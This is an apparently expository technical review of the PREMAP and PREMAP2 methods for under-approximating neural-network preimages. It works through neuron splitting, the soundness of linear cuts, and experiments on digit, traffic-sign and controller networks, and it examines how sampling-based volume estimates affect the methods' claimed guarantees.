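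By this estimate, going from 90 to 95 per cent coverage would take about twice as many polytopes on Cartpole, which has four inputs, and about eight times as many on Dubinsrejoin, which has eight. The estimate applies only close to full coverage, and the reported experiments do not test it because they stop at 90 per cent.

The work per round also grows with the number of inputs. A 784-pixel image would require 1,568 candidate polytopes for each cut, and each cut would narrow the range of only one pixel.

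## Splitting on neurons to reach image classifiers, 2024 to 2025

Narrowing one pixel's range changes very little inside the network. A neuron in the first layer receives a weighted sum of all 784 pixels. If every pixel can move by up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction, the neuron's input ranges over an interval of width $2\varepsilon(|w_1| + \dots + |w_{784}|)$. Halving the range of pixel $i$ shortens that interval by $\varepsilon|w_i|$, which on average is 1/1,568 of its width. Even a thousand evenly spread cuts hardly help. They produce about a thousand regions, but each region results from only about ten successive cuts, so at least 774 of its pixels keep their full range and nearly every neuron that was unstable at the start remains unstable.

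Zhang and colleagues also note that testing a cut along every pixel in parallel can take more memory than a graphics processor has, so for images they split regions by the sign of a neuron's input. The 2023 version of their method already offered this option. The user chooses one kind of splitting for the whole run.

### What fixing a sign removes

Suppose the neuron with input $z_j$ is unstable on a region $R$. Neuron splitting divides $R$ into

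$$R^+ = \{x \in R : z_j(x) \ge 0\}, \qquad R^- = \{x \in R : z_j(x) < 0\}.$$

The neuron outputs exactly $z_j$ on $R^+$ and 0 on $R^-$, so the program can drop the two lines that approximate this neuron, which removes the error they cause.

In the running example, $g = 0.3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ with $h = |x| - 0.5$, and the first lower bound on $g$ over $[-1, 1]$ is the constant $-0.2$. Splitting on $h$ makes $g$ equal to 0.3 wherever $h$ is negative, which certifies every $x$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. Where $h$ is positive, $g = 0.3 - h$, but linear relaxation bounds $h$ from above only by the constant 0.5, so the lower bound on $g$ is still $-0.2$. The coverage ratio rises from 0 to $1/1.6 = 0.625$.

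Splitting on the first neuron, whose input is $x$, achieves less. For $x \ge 0$, this neuron outputs exactly $x$. The second neuron's input, $-x$, cannot be positive there, but the 2023 version keeps the old range $[-1, 1]$ for it and so still uses the upper line $(1-x)/2$. The bound on $g$ is then $0.05 - x/4$, which certifies only $[0, 0.2]$. The case $x \le 0$ is symmetric, so the coverage ratio is 0.25. Recomputing the second neuron's range would show that it is inactive, improving the bound to $0.3 - x/2$ and the coverage ratio to 0.75.

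Zhang and colleagues suspect that this effect on the other neurons matters more than removing the error of the split neuron itself. For a network with 600 neurons, recomputing the ranges with a linear programming solver would mean solving 1,200 problems in every region.

### Choosing the neuron

Verifiers usually split the neuron that most improves the worst-case bound on the output. Zhang and colleagues use a different rule because a better worst case need not enlarge the polytope. They run sample points from the region through the network once, count how often each unstable neuron's input is positive, and split the neuron that minimizes

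$$\big|\mathrm{vol}(R^+) - \mathrm{vol}(R^-)\big|.$$

The rule favours splits into two parts of similar volume, because a lopsided split would leave one part almost as large as the original region. It also takes little compute, since a single pass through the network ranks every neuron.

But the balance of a split doesn't measure the neuron's effect on the output. In the running example, all three neurons divide the interval into equal halves, so the rule ranks them equally. With the 2023 bounds, however, splitting on $h$ gives a coverage ratio of 0.625, while splitting on either of the others gives 0.25. The rule could even select a neuron that has no effect on the output, as long as it is positive for half the inputs.

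### Multipliers for the sign condition

The version of PREMAP that Zhang and colleagues first posted in August 2024, and published in a journal in July 2025, brings the sign condition into the bounds without a solver. They adapt the technique from Beta-CROWN. Suppose backward substitution has reached the layer of the split neuron, so that $g$ is at least $\sum_k A_k z_k + b$. For any number $\beta \ge 0$,

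$$g \;\ge\; \sum_k A_k z_k + b - \beta z_j \;\text{ on } R^+, \qquad g \;\ge\; \sum_k A_k z_k + b + \beta z_j \;\text{ on } R^-.$$

Both inequalities hold because the added term is never positive on its own side of the split. The number $\beta$, called a Lagrange multiplier, plays the same role for a neuron's sign as the penalty weight $\gamma$ does for the output constraint in INVPROP. The program tunes $\beta$ together with the slopes $\alpha$ to increase the smoothed volume score.

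Lowering a bound can enlarge the polytope because the program still has to replace $z_j$ with a linear function of the inputs. The error of that step grows with the coefficient of $z_j$, which the multiplier changes.

The network $g = 0.2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(h)$, with the same $h$ as before, satisfies $g \ge 0$ everywhere on $[-1, 1]$. Before any split, a slope of 0 for the last neuron gives the bound 0.2, which certifies the whole interval. After a split on $h$, the branch where $h \ge 0$ has the exact expression $g = 0.2 + h$. The linear relaxation bounds $h$ from below by $cx - 0.5$, with $c$ between $-1$ and $1$, so the bound on $g$ is $cx - 0.3$. With $c = 1$, this bound certifies $[0.5, 1]$ but not $[-1, -0.5]$, and no choice of $c$ certifies both. The split therefore reduces the coverage ratio from 1 to 0.75. Setting $\beta = 1$ cancels the two terms in $h$, which restores the bound to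 0.2 and the ratio to 1.

Zhang and colleagues state that a neuron split never reduces the certified volume. Their proof relies on the exact function being at least as high as the old lower line wherever $h \ge 0$. In the example this is true of $h$ itself, but the final bound contains a lower estimate of $h$, which can be negative even where $h$ is positive. The multiplier $\beta$ can restore the old lower line, since $(1-\beta)h$ is that line with slope $\alpha = 1 - \beta$, but whether this happens depends on the tuning.

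A multiplier in the output bound cannot help for neurons in the first layer. Their inputs are already linear in $x$, so no relaxation error remains, and subtracting $\beta z_j$ only lowers the bound on $R^+$. A multiplier could still help bound the other neurons. In the split on $x$ above, the second neuron's input $-x$ is at most $-x + \beta x$ wherever $x \ge 0$. With $\beta = 1$ this upper bound is 0, which proves the neuron is inactive there.

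### Where a bound for one sign is valid

A bound computed for $R^+$ is proved only for inputs where $z_j \ge 0$, so the returned set must be restricted to those inputs. For a first-layer neuron this is simple, because $z_j \ge 0$ is one more linear inequality. In the parking task, Zhang and colleagues split on such a neuron and add $-0.99x_1 - x_2 + 0.97 \ge 0$ to one polytope and the reverse inequality to the other.

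For a deeper neuron, $z_j$ is usually a piecewise linear function, so $R^+$ need not be a polytope. In the running example, $h \ge 0$ holds on two separate intervals, $[-1, -0.5]$ and $[0.5, 1]$. To obtain polytopes, Zhang and colleagues compute linear bounds $\underline{h}(x) \le h(x) \le \overline{h}(x)$ and cut the region with a linear function. They write that any linear function between the two bounds "serves as a valid splitting (hyper)plane to form disjoint polytopes". The resulting polytopes are disjoint, but the neuron may not have the assumed sign throughout each one.

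This can go wrong in the running example, where linear relaxation gives $\underline{h} = -0.5$ and $\overline{h} = 0.5$. On the side where $h$ is negative, the program's bound is $g \ge 0.3$, so the certified set depends entirely on the condition attached to it.

| Condition | Certified set | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| $h < 0$ | $(-0.5, 0.5)$ | yes |
| $\underline{h} \le 0$, that is, $-0.5 \le 0$ | $[-1, 1]$ | no |
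| $\overline{h} \le 0$, that is, $0.5 \le 0$ | empty | yes |

Cutting by the lower bound admits every input, including $x = 0.9$, where $h = 0.4$ and $g = -0.1$. Cutting by a function strictly between the bounds can fail too. For example, $0.5x$ lies between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ on the whole interval, but cutting by $0.5x \le 0$ admits $x = -0.9$, where $g$ is also $-0.1$. Cutting by the upper bound is sound because $\overline{h} \le 0$ implies $h \le 0$, but here it leaves no inputs.

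The error is harmless for neurons where $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ has a positive coefficient in the lower bound on $g$. The bound then requires a lower bound on $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$, and both 0 and $h$ are valid whatever the sign of $h$. If the coefficient is negative, as in the running example, the bound on $g$ requires an upper bound on $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$, but 0 is too low where $h$ is positive and $h$ is too low where $h$ is negative. Multipliers can create a further error, since $-\beta h$ raises the bound on $g$ wherever $h$ is negative.

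One sound way to use linear cuts is to require $\underline{h} \ge 0$ for the active piece and $\overline{h} \le 0$ for the inactive one. The linear bounds do not determine the sign in the strip between them. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) uses these three pieces for yes-or-no verification and leaves the neuron unstable in the strip. Its example is a network that computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 as $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x)$. The neuron's input is linear, so the strip has no width, and one cut along $y = x$ is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Repeatedly halving the range of $x$ does not prove this, because the bound near $x = 1$ stays slightly above 1.

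On aircraft collision-avoidance networks, Hjort and Rezine's method needed up to two orders of magnitude fewer splits than ReluVal, a verifier that cuts boxes. In the running example, however, the strip for $h$ is the whole interval $[-1, 1]$, so the method would have to split on one of the first two neurons before a cut based on $h$ could have any effect.

The other sound option is to keep the sign condition itself and return the set

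$$\{x \in R : z_j(x) \ge 0,\; \underline{g}(x) \ge 0\}.$$

Every point in this set has the property, and the sets from different branches do not overlap. Sampling random points can still estimate its size, because running the network on a point shows each neuron's sign. But the set is not a polytope, so software that computes exact polytope volumes cannot process it. It is also of little use as a quick test for a single input, because checking the signs of deep neurons means running most of the network, and running the remaining layers would give the answer directly.

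Zhang and colleagues define the regions in their loop by the actual sign and use the linear cut only when assembling the final list of polytopes. Their coverage ratios therefore probably describe the sign-based sets, which are sound, but the inequalities a user receives may describe different sets. Björklund and colleagues likewise define each half by the actual sign in the pseudocode of PREMAP2, the 2025 successor, and sort the sample points accordingly.

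Ecosyste.ms' *Premap2* describes the released code as building on the original PREMAP code and explains how to run it, but does not specify how a saved result records a neuron split. Anyone who wants to use the saved inequalities as a certificate would need to check this in the source code. Running the network on random points from each saved polytope would also expose large errors, though it would not prove there are none.

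### Handwritten digits

Zhang and colleagues tested neuron splitting on a network with six layers of 100 neurons, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The input region consists of altered versions of an image, and the property is that the network still recognizes the digit. The target coverage ratio was 0.75.

In one set of experiments, every pixel could change by up to a fixed amount, on a scale where black and white differ by 1. Each cell lists the result without multipliers first, then with them.

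| Largest change per pixel | Polytopes | Coverage ratio | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 / 2 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 3.2 / 3.2 |
| 0.07 | 247 / 40 | 0.752 / 0.756 | 130.7 / 29.0 |
| 0.08 | 522 / 290 | 0.751 / 0.751 | 305.9 / 218.5 |
| 0.09 | 733 / 563 | 0.165 / 0.751 | 507.1 / 365.6 |

The multipliers increased coverage most at 0.09, where the method reached 0.751 with them and met its target, but only 0.165 without them. The paper's stated gain of up to 58.6 per cent is the difference between these ratios, so it is in percentage points and applies to the hardest setting. At 0.07 and 0.08 both versions met the target, but the one with multipliers used fewer polytopes and less time.

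The problem becomes hard over a narrow range of noise. With 784 pixels, raising the limit from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of the region by $(7/6)^{784}$, or about $10^{52}$. The method had certified all the images within the smaller limit, up to sampling error, but these make up a negligible share of the larger region, so a coverage ratio of 0.75 at 0.07 depends almost entirely on certifying images outside the smaller limit.

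In the other experiments, each pixel in a rectangular patch could take any value between black and white, while the remaining pixels stayed fixed. A sticker on a traffic sign is one real example of such a change. Each cell again gives the result without multipliers first.

| Patch | Free pixels | Polytopes | Coverage ratio | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3, centre | 9 | 1 / 1 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 2.6 / 2.6 |
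| 4×4, centre | 16 | 678 / 678 | 0.382 / 0.427 | 456.0 / 514.3 |
| 7×7, corner | 49 | 7 / 7 | 0.842 / 0.861 | 6.1 / 6.2 |
| 8×7, corner | 56 | 956 / 954 | 0.033 / 0.214 | 488.8 / 676.7 |

The multipliers improved the coverage of every patch that was not already fully certified, but neither large run came close to the target. The extra computation, which Zhang and colleagues describe as marginal, was 13 per cent for the 4×4 patch and 38 per cent for the 8×7 patch.

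In these results, the difficulty of neuron splitting seems to depend on how many neurons the input changes make unstable, not on how many inputs can change. Sixteen pixels that could vary over their full range were harder than 784 pixels that could each change by up to 0.07 in either direction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that patches in the centre are harder than larger ones in the corner because they make more neurons unstable.

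A low coverage ratio also doesn't mean that the network is easily fooled. For a 10×10 patch in the centre, the whole region met the outer target of 1.25, so by the sampling estimate the network recognized the digit for at least 80 per cent of possible patches. Yet for the smaller 4×4 patch, PREMAP could certify less than half of the patches that the network handles correctly.

The multipliers had almost no effect on outer approximations. The tuned values of $\beta$ stayed close to zero, the numbers of polytopes and the coverage ratios did not change, and the runs took 6 to 10 per cent longer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the score is nearly flat around $\beta = 0$, so that its gradient there is too small to guide the tuning.

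### Cutting boxes or splitting neurons on controllers

On networks with few inputs, splitting the input box usually still works better than splitting on neurons. Zhang and colleagues ran both methods on their three controllers, using narrower input boxes than in their main experiments. Each cell gives the result for input splitting first, then for neuron splitting.

| Controller | Polytopes | Coverage ratio | Seconds |
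|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 3 / 106 | 0.780 / 0.753 | 4.2 / 12.6 |
| Lunarlander | 36 / 134 | 0.751 / 0.751 | 35.1 / 14.2 |
| Dubinsrejoin | 2 / 226 | 0.945 / 0.750 | 3.6 / 34.9 |

One cut through the box can stabilize several neurons, while a neuron split is guaranteed to stabilize only one, so neuron splitting needed 4 to 113 times as many polytopes. It took only about a tenth of the time per polytope, because it does not try a cut along every input. This made it faster overall on Lunarlander.

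### PREMAP2

Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska first posted their successor to PREMAP in May 2025. The successor keeps PREMAP's refinement loop but changes the steps around each neuron split.

One change is backward tightening, which uses the new sign condition to update the ranges of the other neurons. In the running example, the condition $h \le 0$ means that $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \le 0.5$. Neither term can be negative, so each is at most 0.5, and $x$ must lie in $[-0.5, 0.5]$. This box is exactly the region where $h \le 0$. The condition $h \ge 0$ gives no tightening, because the region where it holds has two separate pieces that reach both ends of the interval.

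PREMAP2 also draws its sample points differently. After ten balanced neuron splits, a region holds about a thousandth of the original volume, so only about ten of 10,000 random points from the original box would fall inside it. Too few points remain to guide the tuning or to choose the next split. To replenish them, Björklund and colleagues build a polytope that contains the region and move around inside it by a method called hit-and-run:

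1. Start from a sample point that is already in the region.
2. Choose a random direction and find where the line through the point leaves the polytope.
3. Jump to a random point on the line inside the polytope.
4. Repeat the jumps several times before recording a point, since successive points are correlated.

The polytope is larger than the region, so the program then runs the network on the recorded points and rejects those where a split neuron has the wrong sign. At this step, an imprecise linear cut only wastes some samples.

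The third change is the choice of neuron. Björklund and colleagues point out that the balance rule gives no indication of how much a split will tighten the bounds. They replace it with three scores that estimate how much error disappears on the negative side, where the neuron's output becomes zero. Let $A$ be the coefficient of the neuron's input in the linear bound on a single output, and let $l$ be the lowest possible value of that input. The scores are

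$$|A|\,l^2, \qquad |A|\,|l|, \qquad |A| \cdot (\text{average of } |z| \text{ over sample points with } z < 0).$$

If there are several outputs, the program adds up their contributions. It divides each score by that score's largest value among all neurons, then combines the three scores with weights 1, 0.75 and 1.

In the running example, the neuron with input $x$ has a coefficient of $-0.25$ and a lowest input of $-1$, while the neuron with input $h$ has $-0.5$ for both. The first score is 0.25 for $x$ and 0.125 for $h$. The other two scores are the same for both neurons, so $x$ has the better combined score, although they tie under the balance rule. With updated ranges, splitting on $x$ is the better choice because it gives a coverage ratio of 0.75, compared with 0.625 for $h$.

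To find these scores, Björklund and colleagues ran the method with random combinations of twelve candidates. The balance rule was among the worst, and its use was associated with longer running times. The exact weights seem to matter little, since the five best combinations had average relative times between 0.715 and 0.726, each with an uncertainty of about 0.4.

PREMAP2 skips a branch if none of the sample points fall into it. Either no input can reach that combination of signs, or the branch is so small that the samples missed it. Skipping it is safe for an under-approximation, because leaving out a branch can only lose certified points. The remaining branch must still keep its sign condition, since its bounds may be wrong in the skipped part. An over-approximation would have to include the whole skipped branch, because it might contain part of the preimage.

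### Traffic signs

Björklund and colleagues compared the two versions on GTSRB, a dataset of colour photographs of German traffic signs, reduced to 32×32 pixels. They placed patches of random size, from 3×3 to 6×6 pixels, at random positions. Because each pixel has three colour values, a patch has between 27 and 108 free inputs. The target coverage ratio was 0.90, and each run was limited to ten minutes.

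The experiments used a fully connected network with three layers of 300 neurons and a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of the image. The convolutional network has 28,800 neurons in its first layer alone. A 6×6 patch can affect only the first-layer neurons whose 3×3 window overlaps it. There are at most $8 \times 8 \times 32 = 2{,}048$ of these, more than twice the 900 neurons in the whole fully connected network.

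The table gives the result for PREMAP first, then for PREMAP2. The "hard" rows leave out cases that reached the target without any split.

| Network | Cases | Average coverage ratio | Completed | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, all | 500 | 0.714 / 0.850 | 351 / 408 | 188 / 121 |
| Fully connected, hard | 292 | 0.318 / 0.718 | 61 / 174 | 441 / 225 |
| Convolutional, all | 500 | 0.501 / 0.751 | 244 / 358 | 314 / 187 |
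| Convolutional, hard | 342 | 0.197 / 0.626 | 54 / 185 | 498 / 282 |

PREMAP2 completed 185 of the hard convolutional cases, more than three times PREMAP's 54. However, these counts do not fit the totals. If 342 cases were hard, only 158 were easy, but the table implies 190 easy completions for PREMAP and 173 for PREMAP2. The averages for coverage and time make sense if each version's figures exclude the cases that version finished without a split, which would mean 310 hard cases for PREMAP and 327 for PREMAP2.

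A fairer comparison counts the same cases for both versions. If both completed the 158 easy cases, PREMAP completed 86 of the other 342 and PREMAP2 completed 200, which is an improvement by a factor of 2.3 instead of 3.4. For the fully connected network, the same calculation gives 143 and 200 completed cases out of 292, a factor of 1.4.

In their abstract, Björklund and colleagues describe convolutional networks as previously intractable. The table supports a weaker claim, because the old version completed almost half of the convolutional cases, although most of those needed no split. Part of the gain may come from the hardware, because PREMAP2 processed two regions at a time and the old version processed one.

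Björklund and colleagues tested the new neuron scores and the backward tightening separately and together. The scores alone improved coverage more than the tightening alone, and the combination worked best. Tightening takes extra time for each region, which offsets some of its benefit under a time limit.

In images of traffic signs and house numbers, patches near the centre, where the signs and digits are, took longer than patches near the edge. Björklund and colleagues also moved a 4×4 patch across one picture of the digit 5. The estimated preimage filled most of the region for every position, so the network was robust to random patches, but the certified share was low around the places where two patches could turn the 5 into an 8. Björklund and colleagues suggest using maps of these results by patch position to find the parts of an image that matter to a network. The maps show where the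 network is strongly nonlinear and proofs are difficult, but the network does not necessarily make mistakes there.

### Dubinsrejoin

The two versions also ran on the smaller tasks from the PREMAP experiments, this time with neuron splitting. The table gives averages over ten runs, with PREMAP's listed first. The target was 0.90 for parking and VCAS and 0.75 for the controllers.

| Task | Regions | Coverage ratio | Seconds |
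|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 3 / 2 | 0.916 / 0.918 | 0.39 / 0.05 |
| VCAS | 21 / 17 | 0.905 / 0.931 | 5.57 / 0.16 |
| Lunarlander | 2,746 / 814 | 0.574 / 0.750 | 600 / 37 |
| Cartpole | 1,602 / 1,851 | 0.424 / 0.750 | 600 / 118 |
| Dubinsrejoin | 1,159 / 4,743 | 0.000 / 0.207 | 600 / 596 |

PREMAP2 was much faster on the first four tasks and reached every target. On Dubinsrejoin it reached only 0.207 in ten minutes, even though it processed four times as many regions as the old version. In their own test, Zhang and colleagues had reached 0.75 on this controller with the polytopes from 226 neuron splits, but on a very narrow box. The difference suggests that Björklund and colleagues used a larger box.

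Cutting the box reached 0.75 in all the main PREMAP experiments on this controller, so this older way of splitting still works better there despite PREMAP2's improvements.

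## What the coverage claims prove

Coverage ratios such as 0.207 and 0.75 for Dubinsrejoin are estimated by counting random points, although the inequalities that define each polytope come from a proof. Showing that a controller chooses correctly on at least 90 per cent of its inputs requires both polytopes that contain only correctly handled inputs and a reliable figure for how much of the input box they fill.

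### The verification procedure

Zhang and colleagues use PREMAP to check quantitative properties, which require the preimage to fill at least a proportion $p$ of an input region $I$. The procedure builds an under-approximation $T$ of the preimage and repeats these steps:

1. Refine $T$ by one round of the usual loop.
2. If $\mathrm{vol}(T) \ge p \cdot \mathrm{vol}(I)$, answer "true".
3. If no region has an unstable neuron left, answer "false".
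4. After a fixed number of rounds, give up and answer "unknown".

In the running example with $p = 0.7$, the second cut raises the certified proportion from 0.6 to 0.7, so the procedure can return "true" before it has found the whole preimage.

The region $I$ can be any polytope. If it isn't a box, the program finds its corners, encloses them in the smallest possible box and adds the inequalities of $I$ to every polytope it builds.

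### The two propositions

Zhang and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound with input splitting. For ReLU networks, they also prove that it is sound and complete with neuron splitting.

The soundness proof is short. The procedure answers "true" only if $T$ is large enough, and $T$ lies inside the preimage, so

$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(f_I^{-1}(O))}{\mathrm{vol}(I)} \;\ge\; \frac{\mathrm{vol}(T)}{\mathrm{vol}(I)} \;\ge\; p.$$

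The linear bounds justify the first inequality, and the volume check justifies the second. With neuron splitting, each polytope must also satisfy the sign constraints under which its bounds were computed, and the linear cuts described earlier do not always ensure this.

To show completeness, Zhang and colleagues consider the case where every neuron has a fixed sign in every region. The network is then linear on each region, so the lower bound equals the function and $T$ is the exact preimage. If $T$ is still too small, the property is false.

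This argument needs two further conditions. First, the loop must be allowed to run for as long as necessary. A controller with 128 neurons has up to $2^{128}$ sign patterns, but the experiments stop after 1,000 rounds, and a procedure that can return "unknown" is not complete. Second, the program must set every multiplier $\beta$ from neuron splitting to zero before it returns "false", because once all the signs are fixed, a positive $\beta$ only lowers a bound that was already exact. Tuning moves $\beta$ toward zero but may not reach it.

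### From exact to estimated volumes

Both proofs use the exact volume of $T$. In a January 2024 revision of their first paper, Zhang and colleagues computed this volume because, they explained, sampling estimates alone "cannot provide a sound guarantee". When an estimate reached the threshold, the program Qhull calculated the volumes of the polytopes, and the procedure returned "true" only if their total was large enough.

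In the PREMAP preprint of August 2024, Zhang and colleagues omit the exact calculation and compare only the estimate with the threshold. The 2025 paper does the same and also estimates the volume of $I$. But its soundness proof still starts from the exact volume of $T$, so it proves that the older procedure is sound, not the one in the 2025 paper.

The older procedure could also give a wrong "false". Suppose it uses neuron splitting on the running example with $p = 0.8$, so that the property holds exactly at the threshold. After all the splits, $T$ is the whole preimage, but a sampling estimate of its volume falls below 0.8 about half the time. When that happens, the procedure skips the exact calculation and answers "false". To prevent this, it would have to compute the exact volume before answering "false" as well.

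Zhang and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that sampling does not weaken their guarantees, because the priority of a region is "simply a heuristic used to guide the algorithm". This is true of the priority, the choice of cuts and the tuning of the slopes, none of which can put a wrong point into a polytope. However, the estimated volume also determines when the loop stops and whether the answer is "true" or "false", and every reported coverage ratio is one such estimate divided by another. A sampling error in any of these estimates can make the resulting claim wrong.

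Björklund and colleagues likewise describe PREMAP as stopping at its threshold "with exact rather than statistical quantitative guarantees", but their pseudocode for PREMAP2 tests for that threshold by counting sample points. The instructions for the released code, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, show how to set the threshold but do not mention an exact volume calculation. Anyone who needs a proof would need to find that calculation in the source code or compute the volumes separately.

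### The published results

Zhang and colleagues applied the procedure to four tasks across the two papers. In the VCAS scenario, the pilot's aircraft is climbing and the intruder is descending, and the correct advice is "clear of conflict". In the Cartpole scenario, the controller should push left, and in the Lunarlander scenario it should fire the main engine to slow a rapid descent.

| Task | Required proportion | Polytopes | Seconds | Proportion reached | Volume |
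|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.95 | 2 | 0.9 | 95.2% | exact |
| VCAS | 0.90 | 6 | 5.6 | 90.8% | exact in the 2024 version |
| Cartpole | 0.90 | 11 | 12.1 | 90.0% | not stated |
| Lunarlander | 0.90 | 120 | 429.5 | 90.0% | not stated |

Both papers report the VCAS result with the same number of polytopes and the same time to the millisecond, so it is almost certainly from the same run. The 2024 version gives 90.8 per cent as an exact volume. Apart from rounding errors, this proves that the network gives the right advice in at least 90 per cent of these situations.

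The Cartpole and Lunarlander results appear only in the 2025 paper, whose procedure uses estimates. Both proportions, as reported, equal the required 90 per cent, so even a small sampling error could change whether they are judged to meet it.

### What 10,000 points can establish

Suppose a set fills an unknown proportion $q$ of the box, and a share $\hat{q}$ of $N$ independent random points falls inside it. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the share is too high by $t$ or more:

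$$\Pr(\hat{q} \ge q + t) \;\le\; e^{-2Nt^2}.$$

Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 points per estimate. If a reported proportion was also estimated from 10,000 points, drawn after the polytopes were final, then setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $t = 0.0122$. Subtracting 1.2 percentage points from the reported proportion therefore gives a lower bound on the true proportion with 95 per cent confidence.

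If the 90.8 per cent for VCAS had been such an estimate, the lower bound would be 89.6 per cent, just short of the target. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it allows for the largest possible spread, which occurs at $q = 0.5$. Using the exact binomial distribution of the number of points inside the set raises the lower bound to about 90.3 per cent. If the true proportion were exactly 90 per cent, only about one sample in 250 would reach 90.8 per cent. With about 23,400 points, the lower bound from Hoeffding's inequality would also reach the 90 per cent target.

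The same calculation for 90.0 per cent gives a lower bound of about 89.5 per cent with the binomial distribution and 88.8 with Hoeffding's inequality. The Cartpole and Lunarlander results would therefore be good statistical evidence for 89 per cent coverage but not for 90. More points would help only if the true proportion were above 90 per cent. If it were 90.04, establishing 90 per cent coverage with Hoeffding's inequality would take more than nine million points.

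If a user needs only the proportion and statistical confidence is enough, the polytopes are unnecessary. The user can run the network on random inputs and count how many have the property. This usually also gives a higher lower bound, because the preimage is at least as large as the polytopes inside it. The polytopes are worth computing when a user needs an explicit set of inputs that have the property or a proven lower bound on the proportion.

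### Reused points and repeated checks

The calculations above assume that volume is measured with fresh points, but the pseudocode for PREMAP2 uses the same points to tune a polytope and to measure its volume. Tuning favours polytopes that contain many of those points, so the measured volume tends to be too high.

Suppose 100 candidate polytopes each fill exactly 90 per cent of the box. With 10,000 points, each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 100 estimates would average about 90.75 per cent, or 2.5 standard deviations too high. The true bias is probably smaller, because candidates measured on the same points have similar errors. But with only 100 points in a region, the standard deviation is ten times as large, at 3 percentage points.

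Neuron splitting adds another source of error, because the volume of a region defined by the signs of neurons has no simple formula and the program has to estimate it too. If the program does this by counting how many of $n$ points fall on each side of a balanced split, every split adds a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1 per cent for 10,000 points and 10 per cent for 100. The points that PREMAP2 adds by hit-and-run sampling are correlated, so the formulas for independent points do not apply to them directly.

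Repeated checks cause a different problem. The procedure compares a new estimate with the threshold after every round and stops at the first success, so each round is another chance for sampling error to produce a wrong "true". In the earlier variant of the running example with the constant 0.4, the preimage fills 0.7 of the box, so the property with $p = 0.705$ is false. Three cuts recover the whole preimage, but the loop continues because the third neuron is still unstable in part of the box. It changes sign at $-0.4$ and $0.4$, and halving intervals never produces a cut at exactly these points.

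If each check uses 10,000 fresh points from the whole box, an estimate reaches 0.705 about 14 per cent of the time. After 20 checks, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one estimate has reached 0.705. Dividing the permitted error of 5 per cent by 1,000 allows for up to 1,000 checks and raises Hoeffding's margin from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points. The 2024 procedure needs no such correction for its "true" answers, because a misleading estimate only triggers an unnecessary exact calculation.

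### Small preimages

A coverage ratio can be much less certain than a proportion estimated from all the points in the same sample. Only points inside the preimage help estimate what share of it the polytopes cover, so the effective sample size is the number of those points.

If the preimage fills 1 per cent of the box, about 100 of 10,000 points land in it. If 75 of these lie in the polytopes, the estimated coverage is 0.75, but the 95 per cent lower bound is about 0.67.

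If the preimage fills a ten-thousandth of the box, the expected number of hits is one, and there is a 37 per cent chance of none. With no hits, the estimated volume of the preimage is zero, and so is the target volume, because it is a fixed share of that estimate. The loop in the 2025 paper then stops at once and returns its first polytope, which may be empty. We can conclude from the sample only that the preimage probably fills less than 0.03 per cent of the box. The inputs in that preimage could still be the ones that matter most, for example if the output set describes a dangerous action.

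### A digit image at noise 0.04

Zhang and colleagues also compared PREMAP with the verifier α,β-CROWN on an image of a handwritten digit. When every pixel could change by up to 0.026, α,β-CROWN proved that the network always recognizes the digit. For changes of up to 0.04, it returned "unknown" after 267 seconds, near its 300-second limit, even with an integer programming solver. PREMAP took 3 seconds and returned two polytopes that it estimated to cover 100 per cent of the region, "up to sampling error".

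If all of 10,000 fresh points lie in the polytopes, then with 95 per cent confidence less than 0.03 per cent of the region lies outside them. This does not prove that the network is robust at 0.04, because robustness requires that no input in the region changes the answer, and an attacker would search for such an input.

In 784 dimensions, a large gap in the proof can have almost no volume. Suppose a single linear lower bound has coefficients that all have the same absolute value. It is positive at the centre of the region and lowest at the corner where every pixel has moved as far as possible in the direction that lowers the bound. If it reaches zero halfway from the centre to that corner, every input on the line from there to the corner is uncertified. But a random input has about as many pixels that raise the bound as lower it, so its bound stays close to the value at the centre. By Hoeffding's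 inequality, the uncertified inputs make up less than $10^{-42}$ of the volume, so a random sample of any practical size would almost certainly contain none of them.

Coverage of exactly 100 per cent would prove robustness, meaning that no rival label scores higher anywhere in the region. Because the network is continuous, a rival that scores strictly higher at one input also does so at nearby inputs, and together these have positive volume, which would bring coverage below 100 per cent. But ordinary floating-point arithmetic cannot distinguish 1 from $1 - 10^{-42}$, so a computed coverage of 100 per cent may not be exact.

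A better test is to compute the minimum of each linear lower bound. For a bound $a^\top x + b$ on a box with centre $c$ and half-width $\varepsilon$, it is

$$a^\top c + b - \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|.$$

If this is at least zero for every bound used in the two polytopes, every input in the box has the property. The test takes one pass over the coefficients, but Zhang and colleagues do not report it. They report that α,β-CROWN, which uses similar bounds and the same kind of neuron splits, could not complete a proof. So at least one of PREMAP's bounds is probably negative somewhere, although the network may still be robust.

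### Computing the volumes exactly

When there are few inputs, the simplest repair is to restore the exact calculation. Its difficulty depends largely on how many corners the polytopes have. The table gives the number of inequalities that define each polytope, including the sides of its box, and the maximum number of corners that number allows.

| Task | Inputs that vary | Inequalities | Corners, at most |
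|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| VCAS | 3 | 14 | 24 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 9 | 27 |
| Lunarlander | 8 | 19 | 1,729 |
| Dubinsrejoin | 8 | 22 | 3,740 |

The exact volumes of the 11 Cartpole polytopes should be very easy to calculate. The 120 Lunarlander polytopes need more work, because an eight-dimensional polytope may have to be divided into thousands of simplices, the higher-dimensional equivalents of triangles. This still looks feasible, especially since the program needs exact volumes only when the estimate reaches the threshold. An exact calculation would settle whether the two results of 90.0 per cent meet their target.

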